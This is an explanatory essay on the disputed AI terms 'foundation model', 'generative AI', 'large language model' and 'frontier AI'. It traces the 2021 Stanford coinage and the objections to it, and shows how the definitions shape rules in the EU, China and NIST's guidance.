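# The disputed terms "frontier AI", "foundation model" and "generative AI", and their effect on AI risk policy

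## What the terms refer to and how a word enters policy

"Foundation model", "generative AI", "large language model", "frontier AI" and "general-purpose AI" are overlapping but not identical names for a family of AI technologies that became widely known in the early 2020s. Governments use the names to decide which companies a law binds, and researchers and funders use them to define fields of work. Most of the names are recent. A group at Stanford University introduced "foundation model" in 2021, the British government built an international summit around "frontier AI" in 2023, and the European Union's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models". People who use the names often disagree about which systems each one covers. The disagreement is partly technical and partly political, since a name that excludes some systems may also exclude some companies and some harms.

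### Models, systems and compute

An AI *model* is a program that turns inputs into outputs, such as a question into an answer. A *system* is the product people use, which combines one or more models with an interface, tools and safeguards. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organizations, gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system. ChatGPT combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. The distinction matters in law because different firms often make the two. If one company trains a model and another builds a customer-service chatbot on it, a duty on "models" applies to the first company and a duty on "systems" to the second.

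These models are neural networks, which consist of many simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Those strengths and some other learned numbers are the model's *parameters*. In training, software feeds the network examples, measures its errors and adjusts the parameters to reduce them. Most of the computation usually goes into *pre-training*, which takes weeks or months and uses enormous collections of text, images or sound. Developers then adapt the pre-trained model. In *fine-tuning*, they continue the training on material chosen for a purpose (radiological images, for example), and in *reinforcement learning*, they reward the outputs they want and penalize the ones they don't. Other firms can also adapt a model if its developer gives them access.

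*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of the kind computers perform on decimal numbers. (Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric AI Governance*, warn against confusing it with FLOPS, with a capital S, which is a speed: operations per second.) For a language model there is a handy rule of thumb:

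C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Computing the network's output takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Meta trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Gupta and colleagues list the same estimate.

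Legislators like training compute as a measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts, and several laws set thresholds on it. It is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Gupta and colleagues make a related point about model size using image segmentation, in which a model marks out the object that a phrase describes. UniLSeg, with 170 million parameters, scored 81.7 out of 100 on a standard test, while Google's PaliGemma, with 3 billion, scored 73.4. PaliGemma is the broader model, so the comparison shows only that size predicts performance poorly on a narrow task, not that small models match large ones in general. Training compute also leaves out the computation that happens after training, when people use the model. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training techniques and from extra computation at the time of use.

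### Four ways of sorting

Each term groups AI systems by a different property. "Foundation model" is defined mainly by origin, as a model trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. "Generative AI" is defined by output and covers systems that produce text, images, sound or code. "Large language model" is narrower and is defined by the material, which is mostly text. "General-purpose AI" is defined by the range of tasks a model can handle.

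Whether a model counts as "frontier AI" depends on how it ranks against other current models, so models lose the label as newer ones overtake them. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman et al., 2025) lists GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 405B as models at or near the frontier in August 2024. By the end of 2026 none of them would be on such a list, even if their parameters had not changed.

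Training on broad data and generality usually go together, and Barrett and colleagues treat "foundation model" and "general-purpose AI model" as one category, with frontier models as its most capable part. But they also count MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and video games through play, as a general-purpose system, although it was never trained on broad data. Bengio and colleagues, by contrast, give playing chess as an example of narrow AI.

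Four examples show how the names overlap.

| Example | Foundation model | Generative AI | General-purpose AI | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model behind a chatbot | Yes | Yes | Yes | While it is among the most capable |
| An image generator | Usually | Yes | Usually | Rarely |
| A protein model | If others can adapt it to many tasks | Arguable | Disputed | Only if specialized fields count |
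| A stand-alone hiring-score classifier | No | No | No | No |

Definitions of general-purpose AI can classify protein models differently. Bengio and colleagues include AlphaFold 3 and similar models, on the ground that a model trained to predict the structure of proteins can also predict how they interact or design new peptides. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a different indicative test for the AI Act, under which a general-purpose model is one trained with more than 10^23 FLOP that can generate language, or images or video from text. Most image generators trained with that much compute would pass. A protein model would not, although the Commission leaves room for models that fail the test but still show significant generality. According to *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, a commentary by the law firm Freshfields, a model that only transcribes speech or sharpens images falls outside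 the category regardless of how much compute was used to train it.

Sources disagree on whether a protein model can be "frontier". Barrett and colleagues define frontier models as general. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) refers to the frontier of capability "in general-purpose or specialized domains" and sets no compute threshold, so the best protein model at a given time could qualify.

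The hiring classifier is probably the most instructive of the four, and none of the disputed terms covers it. Suppose a firm trains a small model on a million past applications to score new applicants. With 10,000 parameters and a hundred passes through the data, training would take around 6 × 10^12 FLOP, about a trillionth of what Llama 3 took. Barrett and colleagues expressly leave such small stand-alone systems out of their guidance, while noting how common they are. Yet even a small, narrow model can turn away qualified people because of their sex or race. If the firm instead builds its screening tool on a large language model, the underlying model is a foundation model, but the tool is still a narrow system with the same power over applicants.

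### Vague, or contested by nature?

Policy writers have known for some time that these terms have loose boundaries. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) uses "foundation model" as shorthand for the whole family of systems, and quotes the policy researcher Helen Toner's remark that such terms lack "crisp boundaries". When California consulted the public on a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), some respondents were confused to see "frontier AI", "foundation models" and "artificial general intelligence" side by side, while others liked the fine distinctions.

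The fullest count is in *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review for the Institute for Law & AI, in which Maas (2023) collected 101 definitions for 69 terms. Maas sorted them into four groups, according to whether they describe an advanced system's form, the technical path to it, its effects on society, or its dangerous capabilities. "Frontier model" appears in more than one group because people define it by training compute, by capability relative to other models, or by specific dangerous capabilities. Maas found a drawback in each definition. Training compute may become a poor measure of the capabilities that worry people. A relative standard needs constant updating and stops covering a harmful model once better ones overtake it. Dangerous capabilities are hard to test for in advance.

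The review concludes that the right definition depends on whether one wants to build the technology, study its effects or regulate it. It adds that the field has produced many concepts and may eventually have to commit to some of them. For regulation, Maas thinks definitions based on risk are the most promising, though they still need a good deal of work.

More careful definition may not settle the matter. In a much-cited paper, *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956) argued that for some concepts, such as art, democracy and social justice, proper use "inevitably involves endless disputes" about proper use. He illustrated this with an imaginary sport that has no points or referees, in which the champions are whichever team plays the game best. One team bowls for speed, another for direction, and each team's supporters consider it the true champions. The supporters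 understand the game but disagree about what playing it best means, so a scorekeeper could not settle the dispute.

Gallie set seven conditions for an essentially contested concept. The concept must express approval of some achievement. The achievement must be complex, open to rival descriptions that weight its parts differently, and liable to change in unforeseeable ways. Those who use the concept must know that others use it differently and defend their own use against them. Two further conditions distinguish such a concept from a confused one. All parties must trace their use back to an exemplar whose authority they accept, and it must be plausible that their competition sustains the exemplar's achievement. Evnine (2014), in *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism*, treats the shared exemplar as the key to the whole theory. Bowker (2026), in *When I say … essentially contested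 concept*, includes it among the features that distinguish such a concept from a merely vague one.

By Gallie's standard, most of the AI terms are only vague. "Generative" and "general-purpose" have unclear boundaries, as "tall" does, and no one claims to be the true follower of an original generative model. "Frontier" seems closer to meeting the standard, because being at the frontier is an achievement and what counts as that achievement keeps changing. But a regulator who counts FLOP and a researcher who tests for help with weapons are using one word for different concepts, rather than competing to follow the same exemplar. Gallie wanted to separate this kind of confusion from real contests over a concept, and giving each concept its own name would remove much of the disagreement.

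"Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) comes closer. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, finds that the term expresses approval, is complex and open, and has users who know that others dispute it, but does not settle whether those users share an exemplar. Human intelligence is the obvious candidate, since many of the definitions in Maas's lists measure machines against people. Even so, the leading proposals measure different things. One grades performance and breadth, another compares a machine's mental profile with a well-educated adult's, and a third measures how efficiently a machine learns new skills.

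A legislature can resolve a term's vagueness by setting a cutoff, though the cutoff will be somewhat arbitrary. The remaining dispute is mostly about who should bear duties, which a dictionary definition can't settle.

### Three routes from word to policy

A word can matter as a *legal category*, because the definition in a statute fixes who has duties and what an agency may enforce. Courts in many countries also read legal terms by their ordinary meaning, so, as Maas points out, a judge may not understand "frontier AI" as specialists do. Maas calls it "governance misspecification" when a definition drifts away from the purpose of the law. In the 1990s, for example, the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" above a fixed speed, but chips improved so fast that officials had to revise the figure six times within a decade.

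A term can also act as a *frame*, making some harms easier to notice than others. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes a tendency among researchers and organizations to characterize AI safety in terms of catastrophic risks from future systems. This makes work on bias, misinformation and privacy look marginal, though such work would belong to the field if safety simply meant preventing harm from AI. The argument is conceptual and does not measure whether anyone's attention shifted. A finding by Krafft and colleagues, reported by Maas, comes slightly closer to evidence. They found that AI researchers favor definitions that stress technical function, while policymakers favor ones that stress human-like performance. Maas relays the suggestion that the policymakers' preference might prime policy toward future threats. That is plausible, but people who already worry about future threats may simply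 prefer such definitions.

As a *label*, a word affects who joins a field and who funds it. "Artificial intelligence" is an example. John McCarthy coined the term in the proposal for a 1956 workshop, and *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the proposal was meant to secure funding and did not define intelligence. The name was a practical alternative to "automata studies" and "complex information processing". Similarly, Aguilera Briones says that "AGI" spread as a marketing and fundraising term before anyone gave it a testable meaning.

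### Cause or record

A word's effect on policy is easy to overstate. Here, a word *causes* a policy if a different word would have led to different duties, different spending or a different choice of harms to address. If policymakers had already decided what to do and then picked a name to fit, the word only *records* the policy.

The wording of the Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s, another of Maas's examples, clearly affected what the treaty required. The drafters wanted to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space and banned placing them "in orbit". That phrase left a loophole for the Soviet Union's fractional orbital bombardment system, which could send nuclear weapons through space without, strictly, putting them in orbit. A different phrase could have closed the loophole.

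Britain's renaming of its AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute in 2025 seems more to have recorded a policy change than to have caused one. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) describes the new name as making a shift explicit, and the government refocused the institute on national security and crime at the same time. The *International AI Safety Report* is a smaller example. Its 2025 edition covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, while the 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks" at the frontier of capability. Bengio and colleagues explain that they narrowed the scope after consultation, partly to complement a United Nations panel. Nothing suggests that the phrase "emerging risks" led to this choice rather than simply describing it.

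Dates help show whether a term shaped a policy or only recorded a decision already made. If officials had settled the budget, or the list of firms to regulate, before anyone proposed the name, the name did not produce them. Comparing governments helps more. If two governments use different words but regulate the same companies, the words probably had little effect. Many cases will be mixed, because a term that first records a decision can later shape others. Legislators choose a term to record a bargain they have struck, and years later officials and judges apply it to systems that none of the negotiators had in mind.

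## "Foundation model": the 2021 coinage and the objections to it

Stanford researchers coined "foundation model" in 2021 and have described in unusual detail how they chose it. On August 18, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) announced a new research center in *Introducing the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM)* (2021). That month, more than a hundred Stanford researchers published a 212-page report, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), and the center held a two-day workshop. Critics attacked the name at once. In October, the center posted some of their commentaries with a reply by two of the report's authors, *Reflections on Foundation Models* (Bommasani and Liang, 2021).

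### The definition and the rejected names

Bommasani and colleagues define a foundation model as "any model that is trained on broad data" and that developers can adapt to a wide range of "downstream" tasks, meaning specific jobs. They add that the training generally uses self-supervision at scale. In self-supervised learning, software makes exercises out of unlabeled data, for example by hiding a word in a sentence and having the model guess it. Their examples are BERT, a Google language model from 2018; GPT-3, OpenAI's text generator; and CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pairs of images and texts. They say the techniques were decades old; the scale and the number of people building on the results had changed.

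The report's two main themes are emergence and homogenization. *Emergence* means that a behavior arises from training without anyone building it in. GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion, could take on a new task from a written description alone, an ability its developers had neither trained for nor expected. *Homogenization* means that many applications come to depend on the same few methods. Machine learning allowed many applications to use the same learning algorithm, and after 2010 deep learning allowed them to use the same network design as well. With foundation models, they share the trained network itself. By 2021 nearly all the best language-processing programs were adaptations of BERT or a handful of similar models. The report warns about the combination of emergence and homogenization because every product built on a model inherits its flaws,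 and those flaws are hard to find when nobody designed the model's behavior piece by piece.

The group thought existing names missed some of this. "Language model" was too narrow, since people were training similar models on images, speech and proteins. "Self-supervised model" described only the training method. "Pretrained model" was technically accurate but did not convey the importance of the change to people outside machine learning, and Bommasani and Liang later added that it implied the interesting part came after pre-training. The group also considered "general-purpose model", the candidate closest to the term the European Union later put into law, but rejected it because it did not suggest that the model was unfinished. Other candidates were "base model", "platform model" and "pluripotent model". "Foundation model" won after several weeks of debate and a tournament in which everyone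 in the center had a say. The term draws on the foundation of a building, which is laid first, is of little use until something is built on it, and harms everything above it if it is bad.

Those who coined the term chose "foundation" to describe a model's role as an unfinished base on which other things are built, and to signal to outsiders that this role is important. Most of the objections are to the second purpose.

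### Broad data, many tasks

The definition contains no numbers. Gupta and colleagues complain that policy documents that refer to training on "large" amounts of data never specify how much qualifies, so companies can argue that they are exempt. They think the term is now used so widely that people can apply it to any model whose training data they consider large.

The Stanford report's original word was "broad", not "large". A billion photographs of cornfields would be a large dataset but not a broad one. Later writers have tended to replace breadth with size. Shoker and colleagues refer to "vast amounts of data", as do Korinek and Vipra in a working paper on competition in the AI industry. Gupta and colleagues themselves, in summarizing the Stanford report, change "broad" to "large", drop the hedge about self-supervision and add a requirement that the model show emergent behavior. Stanford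 CRFM also varied its own wording, and the program for its *Workshop on Foundation Models* (2021) described a single model trained on "raw data".

The choice between "raw" and "broad" determines whether some models qualify. In 2014 Jitendra Malik's group at Berkeley took a network trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a big collection labeled by hand, and fine-tuned it to find objects in a different set of pictures. The ImageNet network seems to meet the report's definition of a foundation model, because its data covered a great variety of objects and researchers adapted such networks to many visual tasks. It did not learn by self-supervision, but the definition requires that only "generally". The network doesn't fit the workshop's wording, because labeled photographs aren't raw data.

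Bommasani and colleagues treat ImageNet training as a forerunner of foundation models. Their reason is partly technical, since the cost of labeling data limits how far the method can scale. But they also say that foundation models are distinctive in their "sociological impact", which depends on how people use a model. If a whole field built on one of two identical networks and ignored the other, only the first might count as a foundation model.

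A model of protein sequences raises a different difficulty. The report cites one from 2021 that was trained much like BERT, with amino acids hidden in place of words. Its data come from a great many organisms but consist only of proteins. Biologists can adapt the model to uses such as predicting a protein's structure or the effect of a mutation. They would probably call these many tasks, though a lawyer might call them all one task, protein analysis. Neither would be wrong, because the definition does not specify how to count tasks. Bommasani and Liang take the biologists' view and list proteins among the kinds of data for which foundation models already exist.

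A legislature could avoid the counting by setting a threshold for training compute, but that would exclude some of Stanford's own examples. BERT is the first example in the Stanford definition, and Google was using it in a search engine with four billion users. The larger version of BERT had 340 million parameters and was trained on roughly 10^11 tokens, counting repeats. By the usual rule of thumb, its training took about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/500 of the European Commission's indicative figure for a general-purpose model.

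It is also somewhat unclear whether the term includes fine-tuned models. In the original sense, a model fine-tuned for conversation is built on a foundation model. Shoker and colleagues describe ChatGPT this way, but their shorthand covers both base and fine-tuned models. A rule that uses the term could put duties on the firm that first trained the model, the firm that adapted it, or both.

### Castles in the air

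At the August workshop, Malik called the models "castles in the air" with no foundations whatsoever. His written version, *Response on "Foundation Models"* (Malik, 2021), is milder. He likes the approach of training big generic models and then fine-tuning them, which he says his own group helped to pioneer, but objects to the suggestion that large language models could be the template for all AI research. Malik holds the embodiment hypothesis, which says that intelligence develops through perceiving and acting in a physical world, as a baby's does. A model trained only on text has no such contact with the world, so he doubts that it could lead to broadly capable AI. He allows that this might be a stronger claim than the Stanford authors intended.

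Bommasani and Liang reply that "foundation" describes what the model does for the applications built on it, and that they never claimed such models were the foundation of AI. They add that the models need not be limited to text. CLIP also learned from images, and MERLOT learned from YouTube videos with transcribed speech.

In *Has AI found a new Foundation?* (Marcus and Davis, 2021), Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis take "foundation" in an engineer's sense and compare it to an operating system. Someone writing a word processor can rely on the computer to store and retrieve files practically every time. A foundation for AI, they argue, would have to keep track of the state of the world, store facts in a form it could reuse, and reason about how things relate. It would also need to understand phrases from their parts, have common sense about time, space and causality, draw conclusions from what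 it knows, and represent human values. They see no good reason, "beyond mere hope", to expect this from the models Stanford had in mind.

Marcus and Davis supported the objection with examples. When GPT-3 was asked to continue a story in which a thirsty person adds a spoonful of grape juice to cranberry juice, it wrote that the person drank it and died. BERT completed both "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a" with "bird". Marcus and Davis also doubted that such models could convert 1,256 Indian rupees to Danish kroner, because the models were bad at arithmetic and had no natural way to consult a database.

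Later systems have dealt with all three. A current chatbot can look up the exchange rate and do the multiplication, and it doesn't treat grape juice as deadly. Language models now do advanced mathematics, so the forecast that they would not lead to broad ability looks wrong. The methods developers used give the critics some support, though. Developers trained models on images, sound and video as well as text, and connected them to search engines and calculators, so the model is only one part of the system that answers the currency question. Marcus and Davis were right that the 2021 model had no way to reach the database on its own, but they underestimated the chance that someone would build one.

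Malik's argument is stronger for machines that have to deal with physical space. In the abstract for a 2025 lecture, *Foundation Models for 3D / 4D Scene Understanding and Content Creation*, the Stanford computer scientist Leonidas Guibas calls the state of "so-called foundation models" less clear for tasks involving geometry and motion, and connects this with their training on web data. The panel discussion *From Foundation Models to Working Robots* (Stanford Robotics Center) was about how to get robots from impressive demonstrations to reliable use in homes, warehouses and hospitals. One would expect this weakness if Malik is right about embodiment, but also if the web contains a lot of text and very little data about how to move a robot's arm. In the second case, more data would fix it.

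The reliability objection also still holds, though in a weaker form. Models still make errors that no one predicts, which would make a file system impossible to sell. But Stanford had never promised reliability. Percy Liang, the center's director, called the models "shaky foundations" in an interview for Tech Brew's *At Stanford's "foundation models" workshop, large language model debate resurfaces* (2021). Marcus and Davis ask why, in that case, anyone would give them such a grand name. In reply, Bommasani and Liang say they deliberately avoided "foundational" because it would imply that the models supply fundamental principles. They note that foundations can be shaky, though people don't say "shaky and foundational".

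They are right about the English, but the distinction was too subtle to last. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, attacked the term in 2023 and wrote "foundational" instead of "foundation" throughout. Gupta and colleagues also slip into "foundational". If careful readers confuse the two words, legislators and journalists probably do too.

### Credit and funding

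Several critics thought the name served the people who coined it. Marcus and Davis quote Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech, who called it a brilliant "PR stunt" that presented the models as inevitable. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, believed the Stanford group's concerns were genuine but suspected some flag planting, which would help with fundraising. The AI Now Institute argues that the name equated the models and their advocates with scientific progress. It also cites a 2022 tweet in which Margaret Mitchell, former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, reminded researchers that "foundation model" was not a recognized term in machine learning and that "base model" had worked fine.

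The people who coined the term did get credit for it. Shoker and colleagues, Gupta and colleagues, and Korinek and Vipra all cite the Stanford report when they explain the term. Governments soon borrowed it too. The United States regulated "dual-use foundation models" for a time, and Britain used the phrase in the original name of its AI taskforce. Any successful coinage brings this kind of authority. It is less clear whether the term brought money. The center's members chose its name together, so the group already existed when it settled on one. Donors would probably also have funded a Center for Research on Pretrained Models, though that name might have drawn fewer reporters.

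A related worry was that other research would suffer. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, tweeted that the exaggerated claims would "suck the oxygen out of the room" for everything else. Malik also thought AI researchers tend to over-invest in the current paradigm, and wanted universities to support a wider range of approaches. Bommasani and Liang reply that attention to these models need not displace other work, and that members of the center were also doing research that was unrelated to the models or even contradicted them. This is reassuring about the center's intentions, but it doesn't show much about whether researchers elsewhere would still get grants for other work.

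### "Stochastic Parrots" and the clean slate

In March 2021, five months before the Stanford report, Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the best-known critique of large language models. They objected to the energy and money that training consumed, and argued that text scraped from the web overrepresents dominant groups and is too large to check properly. They described a language model as a "stochastic parrot" that strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning. Google forced out Gebru and Mitchell, who co-led its Ethical AI team, in a dispute over the paper.

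Tech Brew reported that some people at the workshop saw the new name as a way to give large language models a clean slate. The AI Now Institute later made the same charge, calling the timing "notably fortuitous". It mistakenly dates the coinage to early 2022 instead of 2021, so the events were closer together than it suggests. Still, the order of events is weak evidence of a motive. Stanford had another reason to start a center in 2021, since BERT and GPT-3 had just changed how the field worked.

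The report doesn't read like an attempt to bury the critique. It cites the *Stochastic Parrots* paper in the first paragraph of its introduction and has chapters on inequity, misuse, the environment and the ethics of scale. The center invited the paper's best-known authors to speak. Bender and Gebru declined, but Mitchell gave a talk called "Cementing a Foundation of Inequity in AI". Bommasani and Liang concede that the new term might make people forget criticism of language models, or even erase it. They argue that it should have the opposite effect, because a bias in a foundation spreads to everything built on it, while a bias in one language model is a local problem. In an example of such bias from Tech Brew, researchers had GPT-3 complete a sentence containing the word "Muslims", and more than 60% of the completions were violent.

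The claim that the name "foundation model" made people forget the criticism of large language models looks weak. The critics offer no count, such as how often papers on "foundation models" discuss harms compared with papers on "large language models". The older term also stayed in use, so anyone looking for the critique could find it under that name.

A narrower version of the objection is more convincing: the term "foundation model" assumes that someone will build the models, since people lay foundations in order to build on them. *Stochastic Parrots* had asked whether ever larger models were necessary at all, and during the workshop Bender asked on Twitter whether "Don't" was a possible answer. Bommasani and Liang do say that the current trajectory "is not inevitable", but the changes they propose (better data practices, wider access, less concentration in big companies) all assume that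 someone builds the models.

### Control of the resources

Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, was more concerned with who owned the means of making the models than with what they could do. In *The Steep Cost of Capture* (Whittaker, 2021), she argues that the celebrated advances of the previous decade came mostly from data and computing power concentrated in a few companies, rather than from fundamental scientific breakthroughs. Academics who want to work on such AI come to depend on those companies, which gives the companies influence over what the public learns about it. She compares this to the US military's hold over American science during the Cold War.

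Training costs seemed large at the time. GPT-3 reportedly cost $12 million to train, and the AI Now Institute puts the computing costs of PaLM, a later Google model, at $20 million. The Stanford authors agreed that such costs shut out most researchers, and they wanted to widen access. Whittaker thought wider access could make matters worse by adding to the power of the few companies that controlled the resources. A university that trains its models on a technology company's computers gains access but also becomes dependent on that company.

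Improving the models cannot answer Whittaker's objection, because the more people use the models, the more they depend on the companies that make them. Her objection has held up better than that of Malik, Marcus and Davis, who doubted that the models were sound enough to build on. Korinek and Vipra urge antitrust authorities to watch the market closely. A report from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung (2025) warns against "training data monocultures", in which many models learn from the same sources, and explores public-interest alternatives.

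However, companies' power may be shifting from foundation models to the products built on them. According to *Up the Stack*, an analysis of the AI labs' finances, selling a model's output leaves little room for lasting profit, and the labs are most likely to earn it from products that customers build into their operations and find costly to replace. If that is right, a regulator who watches only foundation models will miss much of the lock-in.

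### The term in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use "foundation model" freely. In 2025 ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, held its second workshop on "Foundation Models in the Wild", where Vidal (2025) gave an invited talk. A March 2026 version of Wikipedia's article *Foundation model* lists efforts to develop such models for astronomy, radiology, genomics, chemistry and time-series forecasting. Like the protein model, each is broad only within its own kind of data. In the sciences the term increasingly means a model that one field's researchers train once and then adapt, without implying that it can do unrelated tasks such as writing an essay.

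Policy writers more often use "foundation model" to mean the models behind chatbots, and many of them now use other terms. EU legislators and Bengio and colleagues prefer "general-purpose AI", and Britain's taskforce replaced "foundation model" with "frontier AI" within months. Gupta and colleagues recommend "general purpose" to regulators because it refers to what a model is used for. Barrett and colleagues hedge by putting both "general-purpose AI" and "foundation model" in their title. Stanford decided against "pretrained model" partly because it would mean little to people outside machine learning, but five years later "foundation model" is most firmly established among machine-learning researchers.

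## "Generative AI" and "large language model": technical meanings and legal uses

Statisticians used "generative" in a different sense for decades before it became the name of a kind of product. "Large language model" (LLM) began as a loose description among researchers, and since 2025 the US government has set contract requirements that name LLMs. Neither term had a settled meaning when officials adopted it, so they had to write their own definitions. Small differences in wording affect which systems a rule covers.

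### The statistical meaning

In statistics, a *generative* model describes how the data arise. Let x stand for an email and y for its label, spam or legitimate. A generative model estimates P(x, y), the probability of each combination of email and label, or just P(x) if there are no labels. A *discriminative* model estimates only P(y given x), the probability of a label for a given email, and doesn't estimate how common such emails are.

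A toy spam filter makes this concrete. Suppose a user has sorted 100 emails, 40 of them spam, and the filter looks for only two words. "Prize" appears in 20 of the 40 spam emails and 3 of the 60 legitimate ones. "Meeting" appears in 2 of the spam emails and 24 of the legitimate ones. A new email arrives that contains "prize" but not "meeting". The filter multiplies the share of each kind of email by the probability of each word being present or absent, treating the two words as independent within each kind:

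Spam: 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.19

Legitimate: 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.018

The chance that the email is spam is therefore 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.018), or about 91%, and the filter moves it to the junk folder.

This filter, a type called naive Bayes, is a generative model. One could run it in reverse to generate an "email" of at most two words, by picking "spam" with probability 0.4, then including "prize" with probability 0.5 and "meeting" with probability 0.05. Nobody uses a spam filter this way, so this generative classifier produces no content.

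A discriminative filter could do the same job. Logistic regression, for example, learns a weight for each word, adds the weights of the words in an email to a starting value, and converts the total into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−total)). If the starting value is −0.59, "prize" adds 2.94 and "meeting" subtracts 2.54, the new email, which contains only "prize", scores 2.35, and its chance of being spam is again about 91%. With these weights the two filters agree, apart from rounding, on every possible email, so the user could not tell which one was running. But the discriminative filter could not produce even a two-word email, because it has no estimate of how often either word occurs.

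Conversely, a translation program may estimate only P(French sentence given English sentence), which makes it discriminative under the textbook formula, yet most people would now call it generative because it writes French. Some researchers call this a "conditional generative model". The models behind chatbots fit both meanings of "generative". They estimate the probability of each token given the ones before it, and multiplying those estimates gives P(x) for a whole text. Drawing one token after another from the same estimates produces new text.

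### The public meaning

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion spread in 2022, ChatGPT followed that November, and people wanted a name for programs that made things. In May 2023 the policy researcher Helen Toner set out how people were using the new vocabulary in CSET's *What Are Generative AI, Large Language Models, and Foundation Models?*, an explainer for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. (Toner was then on the board of OpenAI's non-profit, which she discloses.)

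Toner uses "generative AI" for any system "whose primary function is to generate content". She contrasts such systems with ones that classify data (labeling images), group it (finding customers with similar buying habits) or choose actions (steering a car). The spam filter classifies, so it isn't generative AI in this sense, however it estimates its probabilities.

Because the definition depends on function, the same model can be generative AI in one use and not in another, as Toner accepts. A model that drafts a reply to an email is generative AI, but when it decides whether the email is spam, it is classifying, even though it answers in text. Agents have made the distinction harder to make. An agent that books a flight produces text in the form of commands to a website, but the user wants the flight. The obvious example of AI that chose actions was a self-driving car in 2023, but now it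 might be the model behind a chatbot.

Toner advises anyone who needs precision to spell out what they mean by these terms. Regulators began to do so within months.

### China's rules for public services

China was among the first countries to write "generative AI" into binding rules, at about the same time as the European Parliament proposed a clause on it. Seven Chinese central government agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on August 15, 2023. The Measures define generative AI technology as models and related technologies with "the ability to generate content such as texts, images, audio, or video".

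"Ability" is wider than Toner's "primary function", since it includes a model that can write but is mainly used to sort email. The scope clause limits the Measures to services that generate content for the public in mainland China. They cover a public chatbot or image generator, including one that a company offers to other firms through a programmable interface, but not a university's research model or an assistant that a company keeps for its own staff.

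Providers within the scope are responsible for what their services produce, as publishers of online content are, and must uphold "Core Socialist Values". They must use lawfully obtained training data, take steps against discrimination, and label generated images and video. If they discover illegal content, they must stop it and correct the model.

One heavy duty, the security assessment, applies only to some generative AI services. According to the Library of Congress (2023), the April 2023 draft would have made every provider apply for an assessment before opening to the public. The final version requires one only for services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities". The drafters kept "generative AI" as the name of the field but based this duty on a service's possible influence on the public.

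The Measures' narrow definition excludes a bank's credit-scoring model, but the narrowness does less harm because China already had rules for some other kinds of algorithm. The Measures refer to separate provisions on recommendation algorithms and on "deep synthesis", an older Chinese term for much of the same content-generating technology.

A Chinese national standard finalized in 2025 kept the term and added technical detail. *Cybersecurity Technology*, CSET's English translation of the standard, reports that the final version goes further than an earlier draft in restricting the use of personal information and copyrighted works as training data without permission. The translation also says it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

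### NIST's twelve risks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took a different approach and organized voluntary guidance around the term. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), better known by its subtitle as the Generative AI Profile, is a companion to a general framework the agency published in January 2023. NIST takes its definition from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which refers to models that "emulate the structure and characteristics of input data" in order to produce synthetic content. The quoted phrase is close to the statistical meaning, and the purpose of producing synthetic content is close to Toner's meaning. The toy spam filter emulates its data, but not to produce anything, so the definition excludes it.

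NIST adds in a footnote that it will generally use the term for generative foundation models. A small program that invents place names for a video game might meet Biden's definition, but the Profile isn't about programs of that kind.

NIST lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. Seven mainly concern what the system produces:

- information that helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
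- "confabulation", meaning confident falsehoods (often called hallucinations)
- violent, hateful or otherwise dangerous content
- disinformation and other damage to "information integrity"
- help with hacking
- copies of protected work
- obscene or abusive images, including sexual images of real people made without their consent

The other five are leaks of personal data, environmental harm, bias and homogenization, unhealthy reliance on the system, and components whose origin nobody can trace. Most of these could also come from a classifier that scores job applicants and generates no text. For example, an employer can rely too heavily on a biased score.

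The list mixes everyday harms with a potentially catastrophic one. NIST included only risks with some empirical evidence and left out speculative risks from future systems. Weapons come first only because the list is alphabetical. NIST reported that the LLMs of the time gave would-be attackers minimal help beyond what a search engine offered. So the choice of "generative AI" as the subject did not lead NIST to favor or avoid catastrophic risks, and its evidence requirement seems to have had more effect on the list.

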